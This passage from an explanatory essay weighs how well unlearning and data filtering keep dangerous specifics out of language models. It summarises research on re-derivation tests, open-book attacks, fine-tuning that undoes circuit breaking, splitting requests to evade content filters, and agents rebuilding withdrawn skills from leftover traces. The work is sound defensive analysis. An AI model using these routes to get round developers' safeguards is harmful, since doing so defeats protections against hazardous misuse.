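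The Nth Country Experiment is a human precedent. From 1964 to 1967, an American weapons laboratory asked three physicists with recent doctorates and little or no experience of nuclear physics to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified information, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). They reached a workable design in about three years of part-time work, according to a State Department notice published by the National Security Archive. Secrecy about the specifics had delayed capable people without stopping them. Outsiders can't easily judge how much the physicists inferred and how much they found in the library, because officials withheld the list of publications they read (National Security Archive, *1960s "Nth Country Experiment"*, 2003). The historian Alex Wellerstein stresses in *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012)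 that designing a weapon on paper is very far from building one.

### Testing re-derivation directly

Wu and colleagues and the DUMIC paper measured whether the premises remained, and the mathematics benchmark involves no unlearning. A direct test would remove a result from a model and then ask the model to work it out. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes such a test to find out whether AI systems can make scientific discoveries or only recombine what they have read.

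The test starts with a known result, such as the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, an efficient way to find a word in a long text. The experimenter lists everything that leads to the result, including explanations, sample code, paraphrases and intermediate steps. Yang calls this list the forget-closure. After the model has unlearned all of it, the experimenter gives the model only basic tools and asks for an efficient search procedure. Hidden test cases check whether the program works and runs fast enough. A parallel test in mathematics would remove a moderately difficult theorem and ask for a proof that Lean accepts.

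Yang's paper is a proposal and reports no experiment. It isn't clear whether anyone has run the test since.

Choosing what to put in the forget-closure would be difficult. In mathematics, every theorem follows from the axioms, so removing everything that leads to a theorem would remove the axioms too and leave nothing to reason from. The experimenter has to decide which premises the model may keep, and that decision largely determines how hard the test is.

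For narrow unlearning, it would make sense to vary that decision. An experimenter could first remove only the algorithm, then the algorithm and its closest premises, and then a wider circle of related computer science. The success rate at each stage would show how much a developer must remove before the model can no longer work out the algorithm. Tests on other programming tasks would show how much each stage reduces the model's performance on them. Together, these results would provide estimates for a real model of the quantities assumed in the lettered example.

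A model that seems to reinvent the algorithm after unlearning may simply remember it, because unlearning often leaves knowledge in the weights, as the retraining test showed. Yang proposes several checks for this, including probing the model's internal activations and briefly fine-tuning it to see whether the knowledge returns. But the retraining test relies on facts that are independent of one another, and the algorithm is connected to its premises. If an unlearned model recovers the algorithm after some fine-tuning on those premises, the experimenter can't tell whether the fine-tuning revived a memory or gave the model what it needed to infer the algorithm.

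Data filtering would allow a cleaner comparison. An experimenter could train one model on ordinary text and another on the same text without the algorithm and its explanations, then give both the same tools and time. The filtered model couldn't remember anything the filter caught, although it might have picked up hints from what the filter missed. The test would be expensive at the large scale where re-derivation matters most, and a small model's failure would reveal little about a large one. A developer would also have to repeat the test for each more capable model, because it may find a way to re-derive the algorithm that earlier models could not.

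## What happens when the missing specifics are supplied from outside?

A model that can neither remember a fact nor work it out may still be able to use it if the fact appears in its input, such as the user's prompt, a search result or a file. This is because language models compute each word of an answer from both their weights and their input. Suppose a developer has removed everything about Wilson disease from a model, and a doctor pastes in a patient's notes and a page that links low ceruloplasmin and a brownish ring in the cornea to a build-up of copper. To use the page, the model has to understand it, notice both signs in the notes and draw the conclusion. Narrow removal deliberately preserves these general abilities.

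In the toy model, supplying all five removed specifics in the prompt brings the success rate back to 67%. If the developer had damaged general ability instead, the same prompt would raise it to only 12%. A precise method therefore leaves the model best able to use any specifics a user supplies.

Many products already supply text this way through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a library of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) describes earlier work in which models with a large external library matched larger models that had none. A library can evidently replace some of the knowledge a model would otherwise need in its weights.

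### An open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use biology text supplied to them. They took 1,000 abstracts from papers in WMDP's biology forget set and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions about them. The questions were meant to be answerable by experts without the abstract, but hard for non-experts without it and trivial with it. Each model took the test "closed-book", with only the questions, and "open-book", with the relevant abstract in the prompt.

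The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book test but almost as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book test. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a small gap remained because the best performance may draw on information in both the weights and the prompt.

The test made retrieval easy, because the prompt always contained the right abstract and no misleading text. The questions also required little more than finding an answer in a paragraph. A real task might need a dozen passages and enough background to connect them, and a filter that removed one document in twelve probably removed some of that background. A narrower filter would remove less of it. The result therefore shows that the filtered models could answer questions about hazardous subjects from a supplied abstract, but not that they could combine many passages to complete a real task.

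Further training with circuit breaking, which redirects a model's activations on hazardous text, made filtered models do poorly even when the abstract contained the answer. These models also resisted two other attacks better than models with filtering alone. One attack put 16 example questions and answers in the prompt, and the other altered the model's internal activations.

But no model withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned it and then supplied the abstract. This attack probably works because fine-tuning undoes circuit breaking and the abstract supplies the knowledge that filtering kept out. Since the attacker must be able to fine-tune the model, combining filtering with circuit breaking is more promising for hosted models than for open-weight ones.

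### Unlearning that also damages reading

Other unlearning methods can unintentionally impair a model's ability to use supplied text. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, tested six methods on the invented authors from *TOFU*. They asked the unlearned models about the forgotten authors, with and without a passage that contained the answer. Each method made at least one of the two tested models much worse at using the passage.

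The table gives results for three methods on Qwen3-8B. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1. NPO trains a model away from its original answers, while UNDIAL trains it towards altered ones.

| Method | Without the passage | With the passage | With the passage, after a change to the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

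After RMU, a model could respond to a question by repeating one meaningless syllable, even when the answer was in its prompt. RMU disrupts the model's activations for text on the unlearned topic, whether the model is recalling that text or reading it, which probably explains the failure.

Peng and colleagues treat this as a defect, because they had in mind private or copyrighted material that a user may legitimately supply. Their change adds a third term to the training objective:

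L = L_forget + α · L_retain + β · L_context.

The new term penalizes the model for answering differently from the original model when the passage is in its prompt. Adding the term preserved models' ability to answer from the passage and only slightly weakened forgetting, though the NPO model's score without the passage rose from 0.14 to 0.20. A developer can therefore make a model forget a fact but still be able to use it when the prompt supplies it, at least for models of up to 8 billion parameters and facts taught through fine-tuning.

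A developer who wants to remove dangerous specifics from a model might also want to stop it from understanding them when a user supplies them. This would prevent the model from helping a doctor with a paper she already has. It would probably also be easy to reverse in an open-weight model, since fine-tuning undoes both RMU and circuit breaking.

### The argument of *UnUnlearning*

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that unlearning can't control what a capable model does, because a user can reintroduce the removed knowledge in the prompt. They call this "ununlearning". The same problem arises with knowledge that the model never learned.

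The paper's example is a model that knows about six features of animals: ears, eyes, a tail, being big, being striped and galloping. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Even if a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, a user can restore it by describing a big, striped cat. To prevent that, the developer would have to remove a feature such as stripes, and then the model couldn't reason about zebras.

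Better unlearning methods wouldn't solve this problem, because even a model trained without any mention of tigers would understand the description. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need content filtering, which means screening prompts and answers for as long as the model is in use. They report no experiments, but the later open-book test supports their main claim.

They don't expect content filters to be perfect. Whether a request is harmful can depend on its context, and a user can split a harmful request into pieces that each look harmless. A refusal might also reveal which recipes are worth pursuing. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) add that screening can't control what people do with a model's output, since the same answer can serve good or bad purposes.

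The concept of a tiger is also unusually easy to restore, because a few ordinary words define it. An arbitrary fact, such as which chromosome carries the gene behind Wilson disease, is harder to restore, because someone who knows it has to supply it.

### When supplying the specifics is hard

Removal is pointless only if the people a developer worries about can easily supply the missing specifics. For that to happen, the specifics have to be public, the user has to find them, and someone has to recognise that they are the ones the task needs.

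Secrecy is probably the weakest of these obstacles, since most of the specifics are likely to be public. Some may still be hard to find, for example because they appear only in an obscure paper that uses unfamiliar terms. Recognising that something is missing can be even harder. A doctor who has never heard of Wilson disease won't search for it, and the agents in *SkillsBench* often failed to notice that they needed specialised knowledge.

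In the toy model, r is the chance of recovering a missing specific, which can include getting it from outside. After removal, the dangerous task succeeds about 3% of the time when r is 0.5 and about 41% of the time when r is 0.9. These figures assume that the user has to find each specific separately. If one page lists all five and the user has a 50% chance of finding it, the success rate is about 33%. Removal therefore works much better when the specifics are scattered than when someone has already collected them in one place.

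A knowledgeable helper can also supply the missing specifics through conversation. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a programming example in which another language model coached an unlearned one over several rounds of dialogue, and the unlearned model recovered part of what it had lost. A novice working alone couldn't do this, because the coach has to know the subject.

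An expert who can supply all the missing specifics may still want the model as a fast assistant for the rest of the work, and narrow removal does little to stop them. It does more against someone who lacks the specifics and doesn't know what to look for.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model with a search tool may add little danger when its user could run the same searches. This is convincing when the answer is in a paper's abstract and the user can understand it, but less so when the user doesn't know what to search for or can't tell which results matter, since a capable model could help with both.

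### Skills left behind in an agent's files

An agent may have saved the specifics during earlier work, so nobody would need to supply them. In *OBLIVION*, Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an owner withdraws a skill from an agent. Deleting the skill from the agent's official list can leave traces in helper files, conversation records and memory.

Shan and colleagues' benchmark included 88 attacks in which an agent could use these traces to rebuild the withdrawn skill. Without a defence, all 88 succeeded. The researchers put the traces there themselves, so the result shows that such traces can be enough, but not how often real agents keep enough of them.

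They also built a defence that clears traces from several kinds of storage and then tracks whether anything derived from the old skill is about to become usable again. With this defence, 10 of the 88 attacks succeeded, and the agent still completed all 64 ordinary tasks. In a separate set of 30 attacks, the defence reduced the number of successes from 30 to 6. It also lowered the pass rate on 128 harmless tasks that resembled attempts to restore a skill, from 84.4% to 74.2%.

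The reduction in attacks may be smaller in practice. The defence blocked about 8% of the benchmark's cases and flagged another 46% without stopping them. An earlier set of rules blocked the same share but flagged far fewer cases, and 66 of the 88 attacks succeeded against it. Much of the improvement may therefore depend on someone acting on the flags. The tests also used dummy data in a controlled environment.

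OBLIVION leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it addresses a different place where the specifics can survive. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls it "split forgetting" when information is removed from one part of a system but another part still reveals it. In one study the paper reviews, researchers planted invented facts in 50 chat histories and then deleted the original records. Summaries of the chats remained, and the researchers could still extract up to about a fifth of the facts. Deleting all the stored copies reduced this to zero.

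Conversely, a model can still answer questions about material that has been deleted from an agent's memory, so an empty memory isn't evidence that the model can't answer. In a test with 100 medical questions, researchers removed the relevant entries from an agent's memory and also tried to unlearn the material from the model's weights. Searches of the memory then found nothing, but the model still answered 73% of the questions correctly. Some of those answers may have come from general medical knowledge, so the result doesn't prove that the model remembered the removed material.

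### Three ways to deploy a model

The value of removing specifics depends on which other defences remain and how easily new text can reach the model.

An open-weight model used offline has the fewest defences besides removal. Its user can fine-tune away refusals and run it without classifiers that screen inputs or outputs. Removal therefore adds the most protection here, provided that it resists fine-tuning, as data filtering did in several of the earlier experiments. But the user can still download papers beforehand and give the model passages from them, so removal protects best against people who don't know which papers they need. The developer also can't fix a mistake in the removal once people have copied the weights.

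A hosted model without tools has refusals and classifiers as its first defences. *Beyond Data Filtering* notes that these are improving but that determined attackers can still get past them. If an attacker succeeds, removal limits what the model can reveal. Removal also gives the input classifier more to detect, because the user has to put the missing specifics in the prompt. Without removal, a harmless-looking question could draw them out of the model's weights, and they would appear only in the output. A user might still disguise the specifics or spread them over several messages.

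Hosting a model also lets a developer give the specifics back to people who need them. As O'Brien and colleagues suggest, the developer could give one model access to a database of dual-use knowledge only when it is working with trusted users, instead of keeping a separate model for them. The developer could then update the database without retraining the model. However, the removal method must leave the model able to understand and use the text it retrieves, so ordinary RMU and circuit breaking would be poor choices.

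Removal adds the least protection when the agent can search. The agent can look up missing specifics, which is why Wei expected tools to weaken filtering, and it may also find some by trial and error. Removal still has some value if the developer controls the search tool, because the agent must send a query and open a document to get a specific it could otherwise have recalled without any visible step. The developer can screen both the query and the document, and can keep known hazardous documents out of the results. If the user runs an open-weight agent with an unrestricted search tool, nobody else can do this screening, and removal withholds only the specifics that the agent can't find or doesn't recognise as missing.
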